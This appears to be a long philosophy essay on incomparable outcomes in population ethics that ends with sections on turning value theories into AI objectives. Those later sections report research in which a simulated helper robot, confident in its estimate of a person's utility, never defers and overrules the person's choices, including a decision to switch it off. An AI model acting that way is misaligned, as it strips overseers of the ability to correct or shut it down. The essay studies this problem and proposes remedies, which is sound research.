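The collector must therefore violate either Independence or Negative Dominance. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that the same conflict arises under much weaker assumptions, even if extra marbles matter less and less, and even if the collector will accept trades at good enough rates. Complete preferences would avoid the conflict, because at any fixed exchange rate at least one of the two trades is worth making.

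Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. The first job is better than that average in both respects, so it seems reasonable to prefer it to the toss, even for someone who doesn't prefer it to either of the jobs in the toss. They object that Negative Dominance fetishizes overall rankings, when we care about the pay and the holidays.

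In Lederman's alternative theory, which weakens Independence instead, a lottery is worth its average whenever all its prizes are comparable. But the theory has strange results. The collector is indifferent between not playing and a toss for matchsticks, and between not playing and a toss for marbles, yet is not indifferent between not playing and a coin toss that decides which of those two games to play. People usually explain violations of Independence by a special concern for the worst prize, but Lederman admits this explanation doesn't seem to work here. Until someone finds one that does, people who believe in gaps have one more reason to give up Negative Dominance.

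### Endless populations

In these examples, gaps arise because different values conflict. If the number of people is infinite, they can arise even when well-being is all that matters. Suppose the same endless list of people exists in two outcomes, and everyone is at level 1 or 2:

- X: 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …
- Y: 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, …

Both totals are infinite, so adding up the levels doesn't help. Suppose we treat people equally, meaning that swapping their places in both outcomes at once never changes how the outcomes compare. If we swap the first person with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, X becomes Y and Y becomes X. So if X were better than Y, Y would also be better than X, which is impossible. A complete ranking must therefore count them as equally good.

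Now lower the first person in X from 2 to 1, and call the result X⁻:

- X⁻: 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …

X⁻ is worse than X, because it is worse for one person and better for nobody. If we leave the first person alone and exchange the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, X⁻ becomes Y and Y becomes X⁻. A complete ranking must count X⁻ and Y as equally good too. By transitivity, X is then as good as X⁻, which contradicts X⁻ being worse. So a transitive ranking that treats people equally and respects improvements must leave a gap between X and Y or between Y and X⁻.

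This is a small-improvement argument that uses symmetry, rather than intuitions about artists and bankers, to show that neither X nor Y is better. Amanda Askell used similar reasoning in a 2018 doctoral thesis to argue that a great many infinite worlds are incomparable.

We could avoid the contradiction by treating people less equally. One familiar rule adds up the levels in order and ranks higher the outcome whose running total eventually stays ahead or level. The running totals begin 2, 3, 5, 6 for X and 1, 3, 4, 6 for Y, so the rule ranks X higher. But if we list the second person before the first, the fourth before the third, and so on, it ranks Y higher. It is hard to accept that the ranking depends on the order of the list unless that order matters morally.

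Economists usually make the weaker demand that exchanging the places of *finitely* many people in an outcome must leave it equally good. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings meet this demand and also count an outcome as better whenever someone is better off and nobody is worse off. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can select one item from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for doing so. The proof therefore doesn't produce a ranking that anyone could use. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no assignment of real numbers to outcomes can represent such a ranking.

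William Zame proved in 2007 that nobody can explicitly describe a complete, impartial ranking that respects improvements, even one without a numerical formula. The axioms that economists and analysts normally use, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice, can't establish that such a ranking exists. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by showing that anyone who had one could use it to construct a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers that, for every infinite set of whole numbers, includes some of its infinite subsets and leaves out others. Mathematicians can't construct a non-Ramsey set without some form of the axiom of choice. So an impartial ranking that respects improvements either has gaps or has no explicit description.

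Rankings with gaps are easy to describe. For example, we can count one outcome as at least as good as another if everyone after some point in the list does at least as well in the first outcome, and the total up to that point is at least as high. This rule respects improvements and finite exchanges, and it leaves X and Y unranked.

Researchers later asked whether it would help to weaken the condition on improvements, so that an outcome has to be better only when *everyone* is better off. If well-being levels are whole numbers from zero upwards, we can rank outcomes by the level of the worst-off person, which is complete, impartial and easy to state. But Ram Sewak Dubey proved in 2011 that if levels can take every value in some range, a complete, impartial ranking has no explicit description even under the weaker condition.

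These results are awkward for the view that every apparent gap is due to vagueness or ignorance. On the vagueness view, each sharpening of "better" is a complete ranking, so if it respects improvements, it must fail to treat people equally in cases like X and Y. The sharpenings could still be fair as a group, with some favouring X and others Y. But if each also respects finite exchanges, nobody can write down even one. Someone who appeals to ignorance has to say that one ranking is correct although nobody could state it. It is simpler to say that X and Y are incomparable. The results give little support to gaps between careers, however, because with finitely many people a plain sum ranks every pair of outcomes and treats everyone equally.

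## Adding people, where relational views and complete rankings collide

On a plain sum, every happy person added to the world is an improvement, so R ranks above P. Many people think adding such a person makes the world neither better nor worse. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Greaves explains the appeal of this neutrality intuition by what seems to follow if it is false. If R is better than P, we presumably have some moral reason to create the third person, just because that person's life would go well. The reason might be weak and need not oblige anyone to have children, but to many people even a weak reason seems too much.

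Hardly anyone is neutral about adding every possible life. Adding someone at a well-being level of −10 makes things worse, and adding someone at 1,000 may make them better. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, therefore takes the intuition of neutrality to cover a range of well-being levels, not just one, at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse.

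### Why neutral can't mean equally good

Let R⁺ be the same as R except that the third person is at 4 instead of 3:

- P: 5, 5
- R: 5, 5, 3
- R⁺: 5, 5, 4

Suppose that adding someone at either 3 or 4 leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Then P and R are equally good, and so are P and R⁺. By transitivity, R and R⁺ are equally good. But R⁺ is better than R, because the same three people exist in both, and R⁺ is better for one of them and worse for nobody. This is Broome's argument, and it works for any two levels, so there is at most one level at which adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as before.

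The argument gets from "neither better nor worse" to "equally good" by assuming that the ranking is complete. Someone who wants to stay neutral about both additions can deny completeness. They could also let the comparison of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available, or stop looking for a single ranking. Totalists reject neutrality instead.

### Gaps that swallow harms

On critical-range utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 5, R and R⁺ are both incomparable with P, while R⁺ is better than R. This is consistent, but Broome thinks it makes neutrality "greedy". Suppose we lower one of the people in P from 5 to 4 and add a third person at 3. If we subtract 0 for each person, the new outcome scores 12 and P scores 10. If we subtract 5, the new outcome scores −3 and P scores 0, so the two are incomparable. The new outcome isn't worse than P, even though one person is worse off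 and the only other change was supposed to be neutral.

Adding more people can cancel larger losses. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, two people with wellbeing of 30 and 40 both fall to 3, a hundred new people are added at 3, and the outcome is still not worse. Global warming will harm a great many people and will also affect how many people ever live. Broome finds it incredible that this effect on population might keep global warming from being bad on the whole.

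Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. It can mean that an addition makes the world neither better nor worse, or that it leaves the world's value unchanged, so that we can ignore it. A harm combined with something we can ignore must be bad overall, but a critical range makes additions neutral only in the first sense. Broome can answer that people were originally attracted to neutrality in the second sense. Someone who says that a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child would hardly expect that happiness to make up for harm to somebody else.

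But no theory with a transitive ranking can give us the stronger sense across a whole range. The same three people exist in (5, 4, 3) and (5, 5, 1). In the first outcome, one of them is better off by 2, another is worse off by 1, and there is less inequality, so it is surely better. If (5, 4, 3) were worse than P, then (5, 5, 1) would also be worse than P. But (5, 5, 1) is P with someone added at 1, which is within the neutral range. So anyone who accepts transitivity and a range this wide has to accept some greediness.

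Broome's own theory has a similar problem. He thinks there is exactly one neutral level, but that it is vague which level. If the neutral level could be anything from 0 to 5, then it is indeterminate whether (5, 4, 3) is better or worse than P. Rabinowicz points out that this indeterminacy spreads just as gaps do, so Broome can't easily say that global warming is definitely bad on the whole, though he doesn't offer his theory as an account of neutrality.

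Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* presents a harder problem for critical ranges. In a version with numbers added, one population contains ten people at 100 and 501 people at 1, whose lives contain a little happiness and nothing bad. The other contains ten people at −100. Subtracting 5 for each person gives −1,054 for the first population and −1,050 for the second, so the first is not better. Moving the range doesn't help, because some lives containing only good things, or only bad things, will always fall within it. This result is far worse than letting an added life cancel a small loss, and distinguishing two senses of "neutral" doesn't make it easier to accept.

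### Why population size should create a gap

Broome also objects that a gap between P and R would be hard to explain. The usual examples of such gaps involve a clash of values, as when Sartre's student has to choose between his mother and his country. But whatever value people's lives have, R contains more of it than P.

Rabinowicz explains the gap by analysing "better" in terms of preference. One outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Some people would welcome a new person whose life was above level 1, and others would want it to be above level 3 or 4. If several of these thresholds are permissible, we may prefer R to P or P to R, so neither is better. Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist that only one threshold is permissible.

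Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, finds this unconvincing. If conflicting merits explain why neither of two things is better, each should be better than the other in some respect. R does better than P relative to a threshold of 1 and worse relative to a threshold of 4, but scoring well by someone's threshold isn't a respect in which an outcome is good. This objection seems right as long as only well-being matters. Someone who also cares about equality can say that R has a higher total and P has less inequality, but that explanation has nothing to do with neutrality. If the third person were at 5, there would be no inequality, and the gap in the ranking would disappear.

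The position of the range causes problems too. If it starts at 3, adding people at 1 makes things worse, and the sadistic conclusion follows. If it starts at 0, that conclusion doesn't follow, but adding one person at −1 is still incomparable with adding ten people at 1. Nebel calls this the weak sadistic conclusion. The scores are −1 and 10 if we subtract 0 for each person, but −6 and −40 if we subtract 5, so the order reverses.

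To avoid it, Rabinowicz suggests that the range might consist only of lives that are neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people living them. Adding people with good lives would then always be better than adding people with bad ones. Thornley and Nebel also look for gaps within lives. Thornley proposes that there is often no precise amount of a good that makes up for a given amount of something bad, and Nebel appeals to incommensurable dimensions of well-being. These explanations are more natural, but on Rabinowicz's version at least, adding someone whose life is clearly worth living makes the world better, whereas Narveson was neutral about adding happy people.

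### Letting the alternatives matter

Most of these theories assume that how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains. Temkin (2014) calls this the Internal Aspects View and questions it in *Rethinking the Good*. On the rival Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter when we compare an outcome with one alternative may not matter when we compare it with another.

Temkin's main example is a version of the person-affecting view. On this view, we should make people as well off as possible if they will exist whatever we do. If their existence depends on our choice, we need only avoid harming them, and we harm them only if they would be better off in another available outcome. In a choice between P and R, or between P and R⁺, the third person can't be harmed, so neither outcome is better. But in a choice between R and R⁺, the third person exists either way, so R⁺ is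 better. Broome's argument fails because it combines verdicts that rest on different considerations.

The same feature undermines transitivity. In an example adapted from Temkin, ten billion founders live on one planet at level 1,000 and could help ten billion settlers exist on another.

| Outcome | Founders | Settlers | Other settlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1,000 | do not exist | do not exist |
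| 1 | 1,100 | 800 | do not exist |
| 2 | 800 | 1,100 | do not exist |
| 3 | 800 | do not exist | 1,100 |

Suppose the founders, starting from "Stay", must choose between two of the numbered outcomes. Outcomes 1 and 2 are equally good, because the same people exist in both and one group's gain matches the other's loss. Outcomes 2 and 3 are equally good, because the founders fare the same in both and no settler could have been better off. But 1 is better than 3, because the founders are better off by 300 and nobody is harmed. If "equally good" were transitive, 1 and 3 would be equally good.

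Giving up transitivity would affect much more than population ethics. As Temkin notes, people choosing among seven cars often compare two at a time and discard the worse one. If "better than" can be circular, a car they discarded may be better than the one they choose.

We can keep a transitive ranking for each set of options if we let the ranking change when the options do. Greaves prefers to interpret Temkin's ideas this way, and describes a simple theory that ranks outcomes by how much harm they contain. The harm to each person who exists in an outcome is the difference between their level there and their highest level in any available outcome. If only P and R are available, neither contains any harm, so they are equally good. If R⁺ becomes available, R contains a harm of 1 and is worse than P. The theory therefore implies that creating someone with a good life is worse than creating nobody,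 just because that person's life could have been slightly better. Jacob Ross calls this the problem of improvable life avoidance.

The theory also faces the non-identity problem, because it ranks any two outcomes as equally good if nobody exists in both. Temkin accepts that the person-affecting view is implausible in such cases and treats it as only one of several ideals. But another ideal that handles these cases may also rank R above P, and then the combined theory isn't neutral.

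A simpler theory considers only the people who exist in every available outcome. Suppose there are three outcomes: Ann has a welfare level of 5 and Beth 50, Ann has 6 and Beth 1, or Ann exists alone at 5. Only Ann exists in all three, so the theory prefers the second, where she gains one point and Beth drops from 50 to 1. Arrhenius argues in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* that theories which treat people who exist in every outcome differently from those who exist in only some either have counterintuitive implications of their own or are compatible with utilitarianism.

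Temkin gives a separate argument for caring about which people are affected. In one outcome, an endless series of people have welfare levels of −1, −2, −3 and so on. In another, the levels are −11, −12, −13 and so on. The first looks better, because the person in each position is better off by 10. But suppose that everyone in the second outcome would also exist in the first, twenty places further along. Each would then be worse off by 10 in the first, which also contains twenty extra people with bad lives, so the second now looks better. The argument is strong, but it requires infinitely many people. With a finite number, if everyone in the second outcome were worse off in the first, and the extra people had bad lives, the first would also have the lower total.

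### Doing without a single ranking

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one ranking to cover both how people should fare and which people there should be. David Heyd argues that value exists only in relation to people, so a world with nobody in it can't be worse than a populated one. Johann Frick compares creating people with making promises. We should keep the promises we make, but this doesn't give us a reason to make promises so that we can keep them. Similarly, a person's happiness matters if that person exists, but that doesn't give us a reason to create the person.

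On this view, we can compare P, R and R⁺ from two standpoints. The three are equally good for the two people who exist anyway, but R⁺ is better than R for the third person. Unless some further standpoint combines these judgements, there is no single relation of "equally good" that Broome's argument can use.

On this approach, it is partly up to each of us how much to consider people who might exist. One altruist might focus on people who already exist, another might want there to be more happy people, and a third might care most about preventing miserable lives. Each can have their own complete and transitive ranking, but must still respect other people's aims. This resembles Rabinowicz's idea that several rankings are permissible. But Rabinowicz then defines "better" as whatever all the permissible rankings agree on, which yields one ranking with gaps.

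The approach explains why people disagree so persistently about creating people, but it gives no general answer to how much the present generation should sacrifice so that many more happy people can exist. It also escapes fewer of the paradoxes than one might hope. According to Greaves, Arrhenius has shown that the impossibility theorems of population ethics have counterparts about what we ought to choose rather than which outcomes are better. So someone who gives up a single ranking of outcomes but keeps firm views about all these choices will face the same conflicts.

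### Giving up neutrality

Totalists say that R is better than P by 3 and that R⁺ is better than P by 4. Their ranking is complete and transitive, and it isn't greedy. Greaves describes a simple argument for their view: lives worth living are good things, and more of a good thing is generally better. Totalists have to accept the repugnant conclusion, and also that we have some reason to create happy people.

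Critical-level theorists can avoid that conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount for each person, but Thornley shows that any single critical level has an awkward boundary. If the level is 3, enough people at 3.1 are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough people at 2.9 are worse than any population of awful ones. A minor pain could lower a life from 3.1 to 2.9. Totalists put the boundary at 0, so the same is true of lives at 0.1 and −0.1.

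A critical range reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a range from 0 to 5, no number of people at 4.99 is better than one person at 5.01, because if we subtract 5 for each person, the one person scores 0.01 and everyone in the larger group scores −0.01.

### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius and others have proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking can satisfy a particular set of attractive conditions. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, take such proofs to show that we can't avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle.

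The simplest result of this kind comes from Parfit's mere addition paradox. Nebel presents it using a condition from Arrhenius. Here are three populations with numbers that fit Nebel's version:

| Population | People and levels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A⁺ | 10 billion at 100, 990 billion at 1 | 1,990 billion |
| E | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 billion |

Suppose we accept these conditions:

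- Adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make things worse. So A⁺ is not worse than A.
- A perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total. So E is better than A⁺. Arrhenius calls this Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.
- A population of wonderful lives is better than any population of lives barely worth living. So A is better than E.

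Since A is better than E and E is better than A⁺, transitivity implies that A is better than A⁺. This contradicts the first condition.

Parfit suggested that gaps in the ranking could help, because A⁺ might be neither worse than A nor at least as good. We could then no longer infer that E is better than A. But the contradiction just derived doesn't assume completeness, so a ranking with gaps can't meet all three conditions either. With a critical range from 0 to 5, for example, A and E are incomparable. We therefore avoid the conclusion that E is better than A only by giving up the claim that A is better than E. Nebel calls this result the weak repugnant conclusion, and many people will find it nearly as hard to accept as the original.

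Rejecting the first condition, as average utilitarians do, doesn't avoid all of Arrhenius's theorems. Greaves points out that several of them instead use a condition against the sadistic conclusion. Roughly, under this condition, adding people with good lives is never worse than adding people with bad ones. In a simplified version of the argument, let A⁻ be A with one extra person at −1. By the new condition, A⁺ is not worse than A⁻. E is still better than A⁺, so if A⁻ were better than E, it would also be better than A⁺, contradicting the condition. Therefore, ten billion wonderful lives and one slightly bad one are not better than a trillion people at 2. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable will probably find this unacceptable too. Allowing gaps in the ranking again gives only the weaker verdict that neither population is better.

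### The form that gaps must take

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply when the number of people varies. Lederman and colleagues extend his approach to such cases and allow populations of different sizes to be incomparable. They assume completeness only for outcomes with exactly the same people. Their other main assumptions are transitivity, independence, two continuity conditions, Personal Good, and a principle that it doesn't matter who has which level.

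They prove that there must then be an increasing function f and a set S of critical levels such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when, for every c in S,

sum of (f(w) − c) over everyone in X ≥ sum of (f(w) − c) over everyone in Y,

where w is each person's well-being level. Lotteries compare in the same way, by the probability-weighted averages of these sums. If S contains only one number, the ranking is complete. If S is a bounded interval, the result is a critical-range view, which may also give priority to the badly off. If S contains every number, no two populations of different sizes are comparable, as on Bader's theory.

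A key step in the proof rules out theories on which an added life's contribution depends on how well off other people are. Suppose a coin toss produces P with Noor added at 3 on heads, and Q on tails. Another toss produces P on heads, and Q with Noor added at 3 on tails. Everybody has the same prospects in both, so by Personal Good the tosses are equally good. The other assumptions let us represent the ranking by one or more numerical scales, and on each scale V,

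V(P with Noor) − V(P) = V(Q with Noor) − V(Q).

Noor therefore contributes the same amount whether the others are at 5 and 5 or at 8 and 2. This excludes average utilitarianism, the egalitarian formula, and Asheim and Zuber's theory. Egalitarians who reject Personal Good can reject this step too.

Lederman and colleagues also give an example that counts against letting S contain every number. Suppose one person will certainly exist and another has a 50 per cent chance of existing. A lottery in which whoever exists is at level 2 is better than one in which they are at level 1. But if the first lottery also raises the second person's chance of existing to 50.1 per cent, it is no longer better when S contains every number, because at some enormous critical level the extra 0.1 per cent outweighs the gain. This is a good reason to prefer a bounded range to Bader's theory. Adding Negative Dominance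 would reduce S to a single number.

### Which combinations survive

If R⁺ is better than R, a ranking that is neutral about R and R⁺ can be complete or transitive, but not both.

| Theory | Compares lives with one another | Complete | Transitive | Neutral about R and R⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | no | yes | yes | no |
| Average utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Egalitarian formula | yes | yes | yes | no |
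| Critical range from 0 to 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Same-number utilitarianism | no | no | yes | yes |
| Better only if no worse in total or inequality | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Temkin's person-affecting view, two options at a time | no | yes | no | yes |

Theories that compare lives can be complete and transitive, so these comparisons don't cause the conflict. It arises for people who think that goodness is always goodness for someone. If existing can't be better for a person than never existing, then neither R nor R⁺ is better than P. Neither seems worse than P either, so the ranking must have gaps or fail to be transitive. If existing can be better for a person, as Adler thinks, both R and R⁺ can be better than P because they are better for the third person. The ranking can then be complete and transitive, but it is no longer neutral about creating happy people.

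## Turning a value theory into an AI system's objective

An AI system built to act in the world needs an objective, which will favour some outcomes over others. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, the objective is usually a reward, a number that the system receives after each step and learns to maximise over time. Total utilitarians, average utilitarians and egalitarians can all use a single number to rank outcomes. But a single number can't represent a theory that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

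### What a single number assumes

Harsanyi relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states it in full: expected utility can represent a ranking of lotteries if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity. Any two utility functions that represent the same ranking in this way differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

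Utility numbers come from continuity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose someone likes apples best and chocolate least, and we give these utilities of 1 and 0. If a banana is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate, its utility is 0.7. But for someone else, the banana might be incomparable with every such gamble where the chance of an apple is between 60 and 80 per cent. Then no gamble is exactly as good as the banana, so it has no single utility.

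The theorem's converse also holds, so a system that maximises the expected value of a single number acts on a complete ranking. Its designer may think two outcomes are incomparable and their scores are only rough, but the system will still choose whichever scores higher.

Bowling and colleagues wanted to know when a reward can express a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The simplest kind of reward depends only on the latest step. If t is a step and h is everything that follows it, the utility of the whole sequence must then be

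u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount on what comes later. They prove that suitable rewards and discounts exist exactly when the ranking satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two sequences multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t).

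Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no reward of this kind. In a simplified version of one example, a system passes through two rooms and must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. If both orders earn the highest possible reward, either turn is optimal in either room, so turning left twice earns just as much. Designers can fix this by letting the system observe in the second room which way it turned in the first, but adding memory doesn't fix violations of completeness.

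In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that this approach is more general than methods with several rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Weighting these goals settles every trade-off in advance, including those on which the designer has no view.

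Replacing a weight with a limit can violate independence, because mixing two plans with the same third option can reverse their order. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 2. Plan A earns 5 at a risk of 2, and plan B earns 9 at a risk of 3. A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays in the garage, where it earns nothing and has no risk. The toss with A earns 2.5 on average at an average risk of 1, and the toss with B earns 4.5 at an average risk of 1.5. Both are within the limit, so the toss with B is better.

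In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward can only encode goals that rule out incomparable values. They accept the use of rewards but think designers should know what they give up by using one.

### Raters who must pick a winner

Designers seldom write a language model's reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the reward. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores:

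P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. But raters may also split evenly because they don't know which answer is better, or because the answers are incomparable and they pick at random.

Comparisons with A⁺, a slightly improved version of answer A, can provide more information about raters' preferences. Suppose raters choose A⁺ over A 95 per cent of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B. No scores can fit this pattern, because the two even splits require all three scores to be equal. If there are equally many comparisons of each kind, the best-fitting scores predict that raters will choose A⁺ over A only 79 per cent of the time, and A⁺ over B 66 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore gives A⁺ a higher score than B, even though raters split evenly between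 them.

Even this pattern doesn't prove that any rater has a gap. It would also arise if half the raters firmly preferred B to both versions of A and the other half firmly preferred both versions to B. To distinguish these explanations, we could ask the same rater several times or let raters answer "incomparable".

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) prove in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* that a model that learns only from inputs and outputs can't distinguish two ethical rules that permit the same outputs, even if it sees every possible input. Yet choices remain the main source of evidence about values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

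### A helper that mistakes a gap for an error

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how forced choices affect a system meant to help someone. It starts from the assistance game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors. A person has a current plan, o, and a robot proposes another, x. The robot's payoff is the result's value to the person, which it has to estimate from the person's earlier choices. The robot can carry out x, leave o in place, or defer. If it defers, the person either lets x go ahead or switches the robot off and keeps o.

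Suppose the robot thinks x is equally likely to be better than o by 4 or worse by 3. Carrying out x is worth 0.5 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 2, because x goes ahead only when it is better. If the person chooses wrongly 45 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 0.43, so the robot does better by acting alone. A robot that is certain x is better by 4 can only lose by deferring to someone who might make a mistake.

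Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it accounts for its own uncertainty, and even then it sometimes won't. In 1,000 simulated games in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, a robot that used only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

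The trouble with forced choices arises when a rational person has two utilities. Recall the artist's life, with 8 units of fulfilment and 3 of comfort, and the banker's, with 3 and 8. Someone who has no fixed exchange rate but must choose might settle on a weight for the occasion, w for fulfilment and 1 − w for comfort. The artist's life is then ahead by

5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5.

If w averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the artist's lead averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The person will choose the artist's life about 69 per cent of the time.

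A robot that assumes a single utility will treat the other 31 per cent of choices as mistakes. The person seems least reliable when fulfilment and comfort conflict. By contrast, they would always choose the banker's life with a raise over the same life without one. So a robot that is certain of the average weight will overrule the person on exactly the choices where their values conflict, although they have made no mistake.

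As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and giving the robot a separate utility for each consideration. In a demonstration, a learning model recovered two hidden utilities, except for their exact scale, from 100 choices where this answer was allowed. Each of the robot's actions has a list of payoffs, one per consideration, and the robot ranks one action above another only if the first action's list is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person.

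This guarantee is weaker when x and o are incomparable. In their version of the game, the person keeps o unless x is better, so deferring leads to o and acting leads to x. Neither action is better, so the payoffs give the robot no reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot do nothing in such cases, which is sensible but is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the person's utilities.

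Their non-Archimedean utilities give up continuity and let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. For example, an order to shut down should outweigh any number of unfinished tasks. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough, because the value of enough tasks would exceed it. They therefore assign each outcome a list of values and compare the second entries only when the first are tied. These lists can rank every pair of outcomes even if single numbers can't represent the ranking, as with the rule that uses beauty only to break ties in happiness.

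### Scoring lives together

Whether an objective uses one number or several, its designer still has to decide what the numbers depend on. The simplest choice is to score each person separately and add up the scores:

V = g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the state of person i. The total view has this form and can't tell P from Q. So does the prioritarian formula, which ranks P higher but gives no weight to the distance between the two people.

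Friendship is harder to include. Mira and Tom are friends in F, while in S each has a simulated friend, but their inner states are the same in both. If each state covers only what goes on inside one person, no choice of g can distinguish F from S. Multiplying the scores or using only the lowest one wouldn't help.

An objective that responds to relationships has to be a function of the joint state, which includes everyone's states and how they are connected. A simple example combines the egalitarian formula with a fixed amount for each friendship:

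V = Σ wᵢ − (k/n) Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ| + c Σ fᵢⱼ.

The last two sums run over pairs of people, and fᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are friends and 0 if they aren't. If k is 0.75 and c is 1, P scores 10 if the two people are strangers and 11 if they are friends. Q scores 7.75 if they are strangers and 8.75 if they are friends.

Benavoli and colleagues link additive utilities to mutual preferential independence, which means that the ranking of options for one part of an outcome doesn't depend on the other parts. This is often a reasonable assumption, since what Mira should have for lunch rarely depends on what a stranger is eating. But whether it is better for Mira to spend Saturday at a café or at home may depend on whether Tom will be at the café.

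The difference could matter for a company that trains a system on each user's reported satisfaction. If simulated companions would satisfy Mira and Tom as much as spending time together, the system has no reason to introduce them, and it has a reason not to if introductions take more effort. To change this, the company would have to decide what counts as a friendship and find a way to detect one. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, but the vast majority are pairs of strangers, which the system could ignore.

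### Eckersley's argument from impossibility

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) used results such as Arrhenius's theorems to argue that AI systems shouldn't have fixed utility functions. If no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition that people find compelling, any utility function for populations must violate at least one. Eckersley thought this made such functions unsuitable for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The alternative is an uncertain objective, which could be a ranking with gaps or a set of complete rankings with a probability for each.

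Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how the second option works. Three attractive conditions imply that A⁺ is not worse than A, that E is better than A⁺, and that A is better than E. In any transitive ranking, at least one of these claims is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If we are equally confident in all three, that confidence can't exceed two-thirds. Eckersley calls results of this kind uncertainty theorems.

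It is less clear what a system should do with these probabilities. If it accepts whichever claim is more likely for each pair, it accepts all three claims, which contradict each other as before. If it gives each ranking a utility function and maximises their probability-weighted average, it has a single utility function again. The uncertain objective therefore helps only if the system does something else when its confidence is low, such as asking people or looking for another option.

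A ranking with gaps can't satisfy all three conditions either, as the previous section explained, but it doesn't have to imply the conclusions people find most objectionable. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas, 2016) identifies vagueness about value as a promising way to escape the theorems or at least reduce their force.

One objection to Arrhenius's theorems is that each assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of well-being. Someone who denies this can avoid the theorems' conclusions by letting wonderful lives count for infinitely more than lives barely worth living. But Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, proves versions that don't need the assumption by considering risky choices between populations.

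Another objection, which seems right, is that the theorems apply to human decision-makers as much as to machines. A health ministry with no utility function will also violate one of the conditions if it makes enough decisions about population. The theorems alone therefore don't show that a utility function is worse than the alternatives. The better argument for Eckersley's conclusion is that a powerful system with a fixed objective would violate the same condition every time, on a large scale, even after people noticed. Eckersley conjectured, but did not prove, that certainty about objectives is connected with severe unintended consequences.

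### Alternatives to preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to using preferences as the target at all. A preference ranks two options without recording why. In one of the paper's examples, someone can either stay in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may well rank neither option above the other.

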